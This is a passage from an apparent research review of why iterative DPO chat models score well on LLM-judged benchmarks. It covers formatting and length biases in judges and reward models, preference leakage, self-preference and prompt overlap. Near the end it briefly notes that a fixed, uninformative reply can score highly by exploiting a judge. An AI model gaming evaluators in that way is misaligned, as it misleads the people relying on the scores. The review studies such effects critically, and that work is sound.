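SPPO on Mistral used the same prompts and reward model as the two DPO models above it in the table, so those ingredients alone don't explain the decline. The difference between the DPO and SPPO losses may matter, but the two DPO runs also differ from each other by 4.5 points, so training settings probably contribute too. A model may also score lower on GSM8K because it no longer ends its solutions in the format the scoring program requires, rather than because it reasons worse.

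The leaderboard's average doesn't show much of the loss on GSM8K. The Snorkel model lost 5.2 points on GSM8K, but its average rose from 65.74 to 66.31, largely because it gained 4.0 points on TruthfulQA and 2.4 on ARC. The TruthfulQA gain is doubtful evidence of improvement because UltraFeedback includes prompts from that test. The average for the SPPO team's DPO model fell by 1.2 points because of GSM8K, while its average on the other tasks rose.

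Storm-7B's loss came almost entirely in its second round. That was the first round to train the model on its own answers and the first to use a length penalty, so either change could have caused the loss. Shorter answers alone seem unlikely to explain it, because the length penalty in the RLHFlow recipe shortened answers sharply but lowered the GSM8K score only from 80.7 to 78.8.

Storm-7B's HellaSwag score fell in every round, from 82.82 to 78.29. Liu and colleagues note a gain on TruthfulQA and describe the changes on the other tests as minor. But HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so the drop is far larger than sampling error, and the format of the model's answers cannot be the cause because the test is multiple-choice.

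Most of the RLHFlow model's other scores changed little. MMLU rose from 64.7 to 65.3. HumanEval, a coding test of 164 problems, fell from 65.2 to 64.6, a difference of one problem. MBPP, another coding test, fell by 1.5 points, and ARC rose by 2.9. TruthfulQA rose by 7.0 points, but the same doubt about UltraFeedback's prompts applies here.

The size of its GSM8K gain again depends mostly on the starting point. Single-round DPO had already reached 79.8, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 79.6. Dong and colleagues think the model acquired the ability earlier and preference training helped it use that ability better, because 60,000 prompts are very few compared with the data in the earlier stages.

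A reward model that recognises correct solutions could also have helped. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, the paper's reward model was right on 86.4% of the reasoning pairs, compared with 62.4% for UltraRM-13B. But the same recipe with UltraRM-13B reached 78.9 on GSM8K, so the better reward model can explain only a small part of the gain.

### The rejected RLHFlow checkpoint

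The version that Dong and colleagues withheld because of its lower academic scores is the clearest example of chat scores and scores on tasks with known answers moving in opposite directions. Its LC win rate was 44.84%, 7.6 or 13.5 points above the released model's, depending on which judge configuration they used. Its Arena-Hard score was 35.7%, 6.6 points above the released model's. They give no figures for the academic tests.

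On AlpacaEval, this 8B model would have ranked above Claude 3 Opus, which Dong and colleagues list at 40.5%, but on Arena-Hard it was 25 points behind. The harder prompts made the AlpacaEval result look less impressive, but they did not reveal that anything had got worse. A team with only these two tests would have had good reason to release the model. Dong and colleagues say that training for more epochs from certain starting checkpoints can produce such scores, and warn that small models may overfit the benchmarks.

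### SOS-Bench

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found a similar divergence in models they trained themselves. They built SOS-Bench from 19 existing benchmarks, with 152,380 test items that a program can score against known answers. It includes the six tests of the second Open LLM Leaderboard, among them IFEval, in which a program checks whether an answer obeys instructions such as a minimum word count.

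SOS-Bench gives separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The world knowledge group also covers mathematics, coding and reasoning, and more than half of its 22,550 questions come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

Feuer and colleagues applied one round of DPO on UltraFeedback to three models, each fine-tuned on a different instruction dataset. The table shows each score before and after DPO.

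| Fine-tuning data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-SFT-Mix | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

In every row, Arena-Hard scores rose and world-knowledge scores fell. The falls are small but unlikely to be chance, because each world-knowledge score has a 95% interval of only ±0.5. The changes in instruction following are much less certain, because none exceeds two points and the intervals are about ±3.5. The contrast between Arena-Hard and world knowledge is sharpest for the Magpie model. After DPO, it scored 40.8% on Arena-Hard, above the 37.9% that Dong and colleagues list for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but its world-knowledge score fell.

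The UltraChat row warrants some caution because elsewhere in the paper, the same model starts at 4.36 on Arena-Hard instead of 9.2, and DPO lowers its safety score to 46.8 instead of raising it.

Feuer and colleagues also tried other preference losses on the UltraChat model. ORPO, which combines fine-tuning and preference training in one stage, raised world knowledge slightly, to 23.6, and Arena-Hard to 11.5, but lowered safety to 43.1. Arena-Hard scores can therefore rise without a loss of world knowledge.

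This experiment does not include the Snorkel model, the RLHFlow model or Storm-7B, and it covers only one round of DPO. Further rounds deepened the loss in the SPPO team's DPO run, where the GSM8K score fell by 1.6 points in the first round and by 7.7 in the third.

### Why the tests disagree

Feuer and colleagues compared the scores of eight leading models on four evaluations. LiveBench and HELM, two large collections of questions with known answers, correlated at 0.94. Arena-Hard correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's human votes, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM. Preference tests and answer-key tests seem to form two groups, but the pattern is only suggestive because, with eight models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9.

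The judged tests may disagree partly because their prompts differ in difficulty. Most 7B chat models can answer an easy question correctly, so the judge chooses by thoroughness and presentation. On a hard coding problem, a wrong solution should lose however well the model presents it. Arena-Hard's judge also writes its own solution first, which should help it notice errors. This would explain why Storm-7B improved so much more on AlpacaEval. Li and colleagues found that stronger models beat weaker ones more often on prompts that met more of the paper's seven quality criteria.

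The RLHFlow model does not fit this account, since its gain was larger on the harder test. Another result from Feuer and colleagues does not fit either. When they replaced Arena-Hard's questions with ones from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, the ranking of models hardly changed. If Arena-Hard's technical prompts made the judge attend mainly to correctness, replacing them should have changed the ranking more.

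In MT-Bench, the judge scores each answer separately instead of comparing two answers. Suppose a trained model's answers are slightly fuller than its base model's on every prompt. A judge that compares them directly could prefer the trained model nearly every time, while a judge that scores them separately might give both an 8. A small but consistent advantage therefore affects a pairwise result much more than an MT-Bench score, whether the advantage is real quality or only something the judge likes.

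Scores near the top of MT-Bench's scale are also close together. Dong and colleagues list GPT-4 of June 2023 at 9.18 and Claude 3 Opus at 9.00, although Claude leads by 60.4% to 37.9% on Arena-Hard. The RLHFlow model started higher than the Snorkel model and still rose to 8.46, so a ceiling can't explain why the Snorkel model stayed near 7.5. MT-Bench includes mathematics and coding, so better writing and worse arithmetic could have cancelled out in the Snorkel model's average.

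Scoring against an answer key can also miss faulty reasoning. In one of Wu and colleagues' sample prompts, a model has to read a dialogue and classify the relationship between a speaker and a Dr Richard Burke, using the code 2 for parent and child. The base Mistral model identifies them as parent and child but gives no code. After three rounds of SPPO, the model writes a far longer answer that first calls the two unrelated, then calls them a "parent-child duo", and finally gives the code 2. The speaker appears to be Burke's son, so 2 is correct. A program that checks only the code would pass the trained model and fail the base model, even though the trained model's explanation contradicts itself.

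### Length and style control in Arena-Hard

The Arena-Hard scores above are not corrected for length, and the RLHFlow length penalty left it unclear how much the judge favours long answers. Li and colleagues tested this more directly by telling one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, to answer in different styles.

| Instruction to the model | Uncorrected score (%) | Score with style control (%) |
|---|---|---|
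| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Be chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| Use Markdown | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Avoid Markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for detail raised the uncorrected score by 9.0 points, which multiplies the odds of winning by 1.4. The same factor would raise the Snorkel model's base from 12.6% to 17.1%, a gain of 4.5 points, which is more than half of the 8.1 points that three rounds of DPO added. This estimate is rough because the experiment used a much larger model and some of the extra detail may have been useful. Still, greater detail could account for a good part of the Snorkel model's Arena-Hard gain and perhaps Storm-7B's, but very little of the RLHFlow model's, because that model's odds rose by a factor of 6.9.

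The right-hand column comes from a correction that Li and colleagues adapted from Chatbot Arena. They add four style features to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P=\sigma\Bigl(\alpha_m+\sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k\Bigr)$$

Here $\alpha_m$ is the model's strength relative to the reference model, and each $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, either length in tokens or the density of headings, bold text or lists. The coefficients $\gamma_k$ measure how much each feature affects the judge's preference, and the corrected score is computed with every $z_k$ set to zero. This extends AlpacaEval's length control to formatting, but fits one regression to the comparisons from all models instead of a separate regression for each model.

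The correction narrowed the range of scores across the five styles from 16.0 points to 6.8, and asking for detail no longer raised the score. However, it may overcorrect for formatting. Telling the model to use Markdown barely changed the uncorrected score but lowered the corrected one by 6.8 points, slightly more than sampling error would easily explain.

Li and colleagues also compared Arena-Hard with human votes from Chatbot Arena that they corrected for the same features. Across 20 models, style control raised the rank correlation from 0.949 to 0.986. A second version of the test, Arena-Hard-v2, includes a length term.

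## Tests of what the judge models prefer besides length

Length control and length penalties do not correct for a judge's other preferences, such as one for bold text. These preferences can inflate an iterative DPO model's score if the reward model shares them and training changes the model's writing to match. Researchers have tested each of these steps for formatting. They have also tested whether judges favour their own answers, or answers from models trained on their verdicts.

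### Paired tests of formatting

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of formatting with pairs of answers that differed in only one feature. They collected answers to Chatbot Arena prompts from seven open models, selected those with a given feature, and made a second version of each without it. This gave 200 pairs for each of six features. They then had several models choose between the versions, including GPT-4 Turbo and FsfairX, a reward model from the RLHFlow project. A tie counts as half a win, so an unbiased judge would have a win rate of about 50%.

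| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo: prefers with / tie / prefers without (%) | GPT-4 Turbo win rate (%) | FsfairX win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 80 / 19 / 1 | 89.5 | 95.5 |
| Lists | 44.5 / 53 / 2.5 | 75.75 | 68.5 |
| Emojis | 73.5 / 26.5 / 0 | 86.75 | 15 |
| Exclamation marks | 62.5 / 36 / 1.5 | 80.5 | 28.5 |
| Links | 74.5 / 25.5 / 0 | 87.25 | 64.5 |
| Affirmative opening, such as "Sure" | 78 / 21.5 / 0.5 | 88.75 | 59.5 |

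GPT-4 Turbo almost never chose the plainer version. Its preference for lists is the weakest of the six. The paper reports a 75.75% win rate for lists, but its counts imply 71%.

FsfairX shares GPT-4 Turbo's preference for bold text, lists and links, but it gives lower scores to answers with emojis and exclamation marks. Training with this reward model should therefore encourage some habits that GPT-4 rewards and discourage others. As expected, the share of the RLHFlow model's answers with bold text rose from 0.4% before preference training to 41.5% afterwards, and the share with lists rose from 27% to 49%, according to Zhang and colleagues.

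Other reward models have different preferences. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately, is neutral on lists (50.5%) but prefers bold text in 98% of pairs. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove other known biases, prefers lists in 84% of pairs, more often than the original does. The implicit reward of Zephyr-7B-beta, one of the two models DICE started from, slightly disfavours bold text (37.5%), so DICE's gains with Zephyr are unlikely to have come from increased use of bold.

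Because the two answers being compared in this test have the same content, only formatting can decide between them, so a high win rate does not show that formatting usually outweighs substance. Zhang and colleagues also examined about 170,000 ordinary AlpacaEval comparisons involving 258 models and found much smaller differences. Exclamation marks appeared in 23.3% of the preferred answers and 21.8% of the rejected ones, and links in 1.6% and 1.3%.

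Formatting can still reverse a verdict when the contents differ. In one example, GPT-4 compared two correct calculations of the length of a building's shadow and preferred the more rigorous one. After the researchers added bold text to the other solution, GPT-4 ranked that one first. Adding bold text and a numbered list had the same effect in an example about the last word spoken at the end of the world, although the formatted answer, as printed, is missing a sentence. Because these two examples were selected, they do not show how often formatting reverses a verdict.

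Formatting can also determine which answer the judge prefers on easy prompts, which are common in AlpacaEval. On one prompt to categorize a news headline, GPT-4 Preview and a Gemma model trained with SPPO both answered "Arts & Culture", and the judge preferred the SPPO model's answer, which was in bold.

### How training amplifies a format bias

Zhang and colleagues tested how easily a reward model picks up such a bias. They built a training set from UltraFeedback, removed every answer with the feature being tested, and then added a few pairs in which the formatted version of an answer was preferred to the plain version. The base set had about 71,600 pairs before filtering, so the smallest addition, 0.14%, is about 100 pairs.

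| Biased pairs added | Win rate of bold text (%) | Win rate of lists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |

About 100 biased training pairs were enough to produce a clear preference for lists, and about 500 were enough for bold text. The test pairs were built the same way as the training pairs, which probably makes the effect look stronger than it would be on ordinary answers. Still, real preference datasets contain far more than 100 pairs in which the better answer also happens to have a list.

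The researchers then trained language models with a reward model that had been trained on both kinds of biased pairs, 0.70% for bold text and 1.40% for lists. They started from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as the RLHFlow model and used 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Single-round DPO used all the prompts in one round, while iterative DPO used 20,000 in each of three rounds, so both methods queried the reward model the same number of times.

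After one round, the iterative model had about as much format bias as the single-round model, which had trained on three times as many pairs. Its format bias increased much further over the next two rounds. The table also includes two models that other teams trained from the same starting point, one of them with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for training against a reward model.

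| Model | Answers with bold text (%) | Answers with lists (%) | LC win rate (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 76.9 |
| Single-round DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 |
| RLHFlow model | 41.5 | 48.7 | 31.3 | 82.1 |
| OpenRLHF's PPO model | 7.9 | 57.4 | 33.4 | 74.1 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to repeated selection of formatted answers, since formatting is easier to change than content. But their iterative runs also updated the reference model every round, which let the trained model drift further from its starting point, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of fresh answers.

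Selecting answers with a biased reward model has a milder effect. Using the same reward model to choose the best of several answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised the share with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

### Format gains in the LC score

Over the three rounds of iterative DPO, the LC win rate rose from 10.2% to 20.72%, 28.34% and 33.06%. The reward model used was probably the one deliberately biased towards both bold text and lists. The appendix that reports the scores does not specify the reward model, and a figure caption mentions three, but according to the main text, the iterative experiments focus on the one biased towards both features. If that reward model was used, the LC score rose steadily while the model was learning to overuse bold text and lists.

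Even then, the scores would show only that some gain remained after the length correction. Attributing that gain to formatting would require an LC score for the same training with an unbiased reward model, and there is none. The GSM8K score also rose by 3.6 points, and formatting should not help much with arithmetic.

The paired test allows a rough estimate of how much formatting could explain. A win rate of 89.5% for bold text means that it multiplies the odds of winning by $0.895/0.105\approx 8.5$. If the factor $k$ were the same in ordinary comparisons, adding the feature would raise a win probability $p$ to

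$$p'=\frac{kp}{1-p+kp}$$

For the starting model, with $p=0.102$, bold text would raise the chance of winning to 49%, a gain of 39 points per answer. A list would add 16 points, based on the published win rate for lists. Multiplying each gain by the increase in the share of answers with that feature gives a total of about 15 of the 23 LC points that iterative DPO added. For the RLHFlow model, the total is about 20 of 21 points.

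These estimates are probably much too high, since the factor comes from pairs that differed only in formatting, but they show that AlpacaEval scores alone cannot rule out a large contribution from formatting. The OpenRLHF model is better evidence that other improvements matter. It reached an LC score of 33.4% with bold text in only 7.9% of its answers, and the same calculation explains at most 8 points of its 23-point gain. However, that model also used many lists and got slightly worse at GSM8K.

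### Re-ranking models with a debiased reward model

Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from a reward model. They had the model give each answer a quality score $r^A$ and a format score $r^D$, and trained the sum $r^A+r^D$ to predict which answer was preferred. An extra loss term pushed the correlation between $r^A$ and the amount of formatting towards zero, and raised the correlation between $r^D$ and the amount of formatting. The format score could then account for the preference for bold text and lists, and the quality score could rank answers without it.

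This treatment reduced the share of pairs in which the reward model preferred bold text from 89% to 50.5%, and the share in which it preferred lists from 92.5% to 53%. On RewardBench pairs that didn't differ in formatting, its accuracy fell from 98.3% to 97.2% on chat and rose from 85.1% to 89.7% on reasoning. Deleting every pair with formatted answers also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and lowered accuracy in all four RewardBench categories.

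The researchers ranked eight models on the AlpacaEval prompts with a standard reward model and with the debiased one.

| Model | Rank, standard | Rank, debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 1 | 2 |
| OpenPipe's mixture of GPT-4 Turbo agents | 7 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 5 | 4 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WPO | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Preview | 8 | 7 |
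| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6 | 8 |

All four Llama models fell in the debiased ranking, and all four closed models or systems rose. Formatting had therefore helped the Llama models, at least with this reward model. But the ranking still puts an 8B model above GPT-4 Preview, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that a reward model built on Llama favours answers from Llama models.

The most useful comparison for preference training is between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the version trained further with WPO, a variant of DPO. The WPO model ranks two places higher in both columns, so its advantage does not seem to depend on bold text or lists. But ranks don't show the size of the advantage, so debiasing could have reduced it without changing the order.

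### The RLHFlow model's two LC scores

A judge's verdicts also depend on how the evaluation software queries it. The RLHFlow model's two LC win rates, 37.2% and 31.3%, come from different configurations of the GPT-4 judge. The first version of the paper used 37.2% in its main results, and the revised version uses 31.3%. In the revision, Dong and colleagues say the configuration that produced 37.2% agrees better with human evaluation.

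The change affects how the RLHFlow model compares with other models, whose scores are the same in both versions. Its score drops from 37.2% to 31.3%, which moves it from ahead of Llama-3-70B-Instruct (34.4%) to behind it. Its lead over the team's single-round DPO model shrinks from 14.7 points to 8.8. The first version probably compared scores from different configurations, and if so, the smaller lead is fairer.

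If the judge configuration that produced the 37.2% agreed with people more often on average, that would be a reason to prefer it, but only if every model in the comparison were scored with it. It might still not be more accurate for this particular model, because a judge can agree with people more often overall and still overrate one style of answer.

The paper's result on length penalties still holds after the change. The penalised model leads the unpenalised model in both the first version, where it scored 41.9%, and the revision, where it scored 38.1%.

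### Preference leakage from GPT-4 to Storm-7B

Of the three main models, Storm-7B depends most directly on GPT-4 for both its training and its final score. GPT-4's rankings in Nectar determined its first training pairs and were used to train the reward model for later rounds. GPT-4 Preview then graded the finished model. Liu and colleagues list their use of GPT-4 in place of human judgment as one of the study's limitations.

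In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a link of this kind can inflate a score. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each model's answers. They then compared the student models in pairs, with each teacher in turn as the judge.

Let $W_{AB}$ be the win rate of teacher $A$'s student when teacher $B$ is the judge, and let $\bar W_A$ be the average of $W_{AA}$ and $W_{AB}$. The preference leakage score for the two teachers is

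$$\frac12\left(\frac{W_{AA}-\bar W_A}{\bar W_A}+\frac{W_{BB}-\bar W_B}{\bar W_B}\right)$$

If each student wins 60% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other teacher, the score is 20%. Answer quality alone cannot produce this result, because both judges compare the same answers.

Averaged over AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama.

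These students learned to imitate their teachers' text, whereas the iterative DPO models learned mostly from rankings. Li, Sun and colleagues also tested learning from rankings. They fine-tuned Mistral on human-written data, sampled two answers to each prompt, had GPT-4o or Gemini choose between them, and trained with DPO on those choices. Storm-7B's later rounds were similar, but used a reward model instead of a language model as the judge.

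| Training or relationship | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the judge's answers | 18.4 | 28.7 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning on answers from a model in the judge's series | 7.6 | 10.1 | 8.9 |
| Fine-tuning on answers from an older or newer series | 2.2 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| DPO on the judge's verdicts | 2.7 | 7.7 | 5.2 |

With DPO, leakage on AlpacaEval was 2.7%, or a difference of about 2.7 points between the two judges if the students are evenly matched. Sampling error could account for that difference. Leakage of this size would explain very little of Storm-7B's 32.8-point LC gain.

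However, the experiment covers only one round of DPO, and Zhang and colleagues found that further rounds considerably strengthened a format bias. Storm-7B is also linked to its judge less directly, through a reward model, which could weaken the effect. Leakage could plausibly add several points to Storm-7B's score, but the evidence does not support attributing most of the gain to it.

Part of the leakage seems to come from formatting. When Li, Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers without their characteristic formatting, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.8% for GPT-4o and Gemini and from 18.8% to 14.5% for Llama and Gemini. Changing only the wording also lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini, to 11.2%, so some of the drop may come from one model rewriting all the answers in its own way.

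The judges can favour a student's answers without recognising them. When the researchers asked the judges to recognise these answers, their accuracy was close to chance. A small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82.4% of the time, so the students' answers did differ detectably.

### Self-preference

On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Preview compares each model's answers with its own. A preference for its own text would therefore lower the scores of the iterative DPO models. This preference could contribute to their gains only if training made their answers more like GPT-4's and so reduced the disadvantage.

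Self-preference is difficult to measure because a strong model's answers may be better. Several studies therefore count only the cases where the judge's own answer is worse, according to an answer key or other judges. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model probably also judges badly on the questions it answers badly, so it may choose its own inferior answer through confusion rather than self-preference.

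They therefore added a control, replacing the judge's answer to each such question with an equally unsuccessful one from another model and recording how often the judge chose the replacement. Only the difference between the rates at which the judge chose its own answer and the replacement counts as self-preference. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect on average, and for about 79% on AlpacaEval data.

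The remaining effect on AlpacaEval varied with the judge. Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters showed no positive effect, but the effect was 4.9 percentage points at 7B, 9.2 at 14B and 11.9 at 32B. Roytburg and colleagues found the reverse for GPT-4 on news summaries, where it chose its own inferior summaries 47–49% of the time and equally inferior ones from other models 67–70% of the time. This weakens the case that GPT-4 favours text because it wrote it, although summaries are a different task and these samples had only 59 and 104 cases.

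Newer judges show a similar gap between raw and controlled results. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own answers an average of 0.86 points higher than other models' answers, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappears in the controlled results.

A judge's preference for an answer may depend more on the judge's training than on whether it wrote the answer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that response style and the judge's post-training data influence self-preference. This fits the leakage experiments, in which a judge favoured answers from another model that had learned from it.

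### Changing the judge

A direct way to measure a judge's influence is to have different judges compare the same answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did this with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total.

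Their method shows why simple comparisons can mislead. Let $P(j,c)$ be the average support that judge $j$ gives to answers from family $c$, with a win counting as 1 and a tie as 0.5. They write it as

$$P(j,c)=\tfrac12+b_c+\gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is the general strength of the family's answers and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support from that particular judge. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mixes the two terms. Comparing different judges' support for the same family cancels $b_c$ and leaves only the judge's preference.

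Qwen and Yi each scored 7.6 percentage points higher with their own family's judge than with the other judges. Qwen's answers received 0.620 from the Qwen judge and 0.544 from the others, and Yi's received 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the others. This equal bias is hidden when each judge's scores are viewed alone, because the Qwen judge looks strongly biased (it gave the other families an average of 0.460) and the Yi judge looks unbiased (it gave the others 0.501).

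The advantage averaged 6.7 points across all four families. Awuni and colleagues compare this with the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard in May 2026, where the median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten was 1.09 LC points. The scales differ, but the comparison suggests that the choice of judge can matter more than the margins that often separate models. Including one judge from the same family as a candidate changed 18.5% of a panel's outcomes relative to a balanced panel.

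Familiarity may explain part of the preference. Judges assigned about twice the probability per token to answers from their own family as to answers from other families. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although more predictable text may also be of higher quality. A model trained on GPT-4's rankings could benefit in the same way if its answers become more predictable to GPT-4. This is a conjecture, because Awuni and colleagues tested only open judges.

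Their judges were also much less stable than a good evaluation requires. Swapping the order of the answers reversed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. The researchers treated these reversals as ties, which hides any family preference on those pairs. The 6.7 points may therefore underestimate the family preference of a more consistent judge.

Switching between versions of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge can have a larger effect on absolute scores. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's LC win rate, for example, differed by 15 points between the LD-DPO experiments and the public leaderboard. The gain from training may not change by the same amount, because the starting model's score shifts too. DICE's gains, for instance, also appeared with Mistral Large as the judge.

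### Agreement between GPT-4 and people

The main reply to these criticisms is that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. Li, Sun and colleagues also cite a rank correlation of 96.7% between Arena-Hard and human votes on hard prompts. People also tend to favour bold text and lists, though less strongly than GPT-4. If users find organised answers easier to read, a model that learns to organise its answers has improved, and judges should reward it.

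Sample answers from Dong and colleagues support this view. When asked for the best exercises for beginners, their single-round model lists ten in a single block of text, repeating squats and lunges. The iterative model lists eight, with names in bold, and explains how to do each one and usually how many repetitions to do. The judge may have favored the bold text, but the answer is also more useful to a beginner.

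A judge can agree with people on most prompts and still be biased enough to change a model's score. Suppose people prefer a model's response to the reference response on half the prompts, and the judge disagrees with them on 20% of prompts. The model's win rate stays at 50% if those disagreements favour each side equally, but rises to 70% if they all favour the model. Agreement is 80% in either case.

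Li, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4's errors tend to favour models related to it. They collected human-labelled comparisons in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-family output, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing the related model's answer was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly choosing the other answer. Adjusting the verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

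Judge models' agreement with humans on ordinary answers may also not carry over to answers optimised to please a judge. In the extreme case, a fixed reply with no useful information can score highly on automated chat evaluations if its wording exploits the judge. The iterative DPO models are nowhere near that extreme, but human verdicts on their answers would be more informative than general agreement figures.

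## Overlap between training prompts and evaluation prompts

A model can also score well because it was trained on the test questions. A training prompt can duplicate a test prompt, paraphrase it, or contain a different request on a similar subject or in a similar style. Duplicates and close paraphrases can inflate a score without improving the model more broadly. Training on merely similar requests is legitimate, but it can improve a model more on AlpacaEval than on other requests.

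*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open chat models, shows how much training on prompts similar to those in an evaluation can matter. Leaving WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, out of the 8B model's fine-tuning data lowered the model's LC win rate from 12.4% to 7.5%, while its average over 12 evaluations fell only from 60.1 to 58.9. The team had cleaned or dropped any dataset that overlapped with more than 2% of a test, so copied prompts probably explain little of the drop in win rate. But WildChat's answers came from GPT-4, so the model may have learned GPT-4's way of answering as well as what users tend to ask.

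### Practice without reference answers

Ordinary fine-tuning data pair each prompt with an answer that the model can memorise. *Tulu 3* reports that performance dropped slightly after the team removed overlapping prompts from such data. Iterative DPO usually provides no outside answers to memorise.

Training on an evaluation prompt can raise a model's score on that prompt if the judge and the reward model rank responses similarly, because the model learns to give the kind of answer the judge rates highly. The effect of one prompt is probably small, since it supplies one of about 20,000 pairs in a single round.

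Best-of-16 selection gives a rough estimate of this benefit, because it applies the reward model directly to the test prompts. Using PairRM to choose among the Snorkel model's answers raised the raw win rate by 4.6 points. A benefit of that size on 5% of the prompts would add about 0.2 points to the overall score. Training can change answers more than selection does, so the benefit could be larger.

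Storm-7B is an exception because its first round used answers already in Nectar, so an overlapping prompt in that round would have come with two outside answers. Dong and colleagues also used outside answers, including some from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that users shared online, but only to fine-tune their starting model. Any benefit from those answers is already included in that model's 10.2% LC win rate and doesn't count towards the later gain.

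### Where the prompts came from

| Model or test | Source of prompts |
|---|---|
| Snorkel model and SPPO | UltraFeedback |
| RLHFlow model | UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, OpenOrca, UltraInteract, Capybara and DIBT-10K |
| Storm-7B | Nectar, after a filter for overlap with AlpacaEval |
| AlpacaEval | AlpacaFarm, an earlier set of general instructions |
| Arena-Hard | Questions that visitors typed into Chatbot Arena |
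| MT-Bench | Questions written for the test |

The training sets and the three chat tests share no named source, but UltraFeedback combines prompts from several sources. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) lists 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT and 10,000 each from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, two collections of instructions. The rest come from FLAN, a large collection of language tasks, and from FalseQA and TruthfulQA, two sets of questions about false beliefs. TruthfulQA is also one of the tests used to grade the finished models.

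UltraFeedback includes prompts from ShareGPT, and Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena. Both sources record what people ask chatbots, so UltraFeedback and Arena-Hard contain prompts of the same kind. Liu and colleagues do not say where Nectar's prompts came from.

### Measured overlap

Cui and colleagues searched UltraFeedback for any run of 13 words that also appeared in AlpacaEval or in the test sets of Evol-Instruct and UltraChat. They found 48 matching samples and removed them. Even if each had matched a different AlpacaEval prompt, they would have covered only 6% of that test. The Snorkel and SPPO prompts had therefore already been filtered for overlap with AlpacaEval. Cui and colleagues did not check other tests thoroughly and advise users to do so. They could not have checked Arena-Hard, which appeared the following year.

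*Tulu 3* uses a different rule, based on runs of eight tokens. A token in a test prompt counts as matched if it belongs to an eight-token run that also appears in a given training prompt. If more than half of the test prompt's tokens match the same training prompt, the two overlap. The team published every overlap above 5%, including these:

| Prompt collection | Share of AlpacaEval prompts (%) | Share of TruthfulQA prompts (%) |
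|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 46.5 | 9.2 |
| ShareGPT | 19.2 | 19.1 |
| OpenAssistant 2 | 18.3 | 5 or less |

The paper warns that records of real chatbot use often overlap with existing tests, likely in part because people paste test questions into chatbots. The ShareGPT figure is the most relevant because UltraFeedback includes ShareGPT prompts. It does not apply directly, because UltraFeedback used only a sample of those prompts and Cui and colleagues then removed the matches they found.

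A small share of training prompts can overlap with much of a test. Evol CodeAlpaca, a coding dataset, overlapped with 70.7% of HumanEval, but *Tulu 3* removed only 3.5% of the dataset to clean it. A low rate of overlap among training prompts is therefore little reassurance unless the report also gives the share of the test that the overlapping prompts cover.

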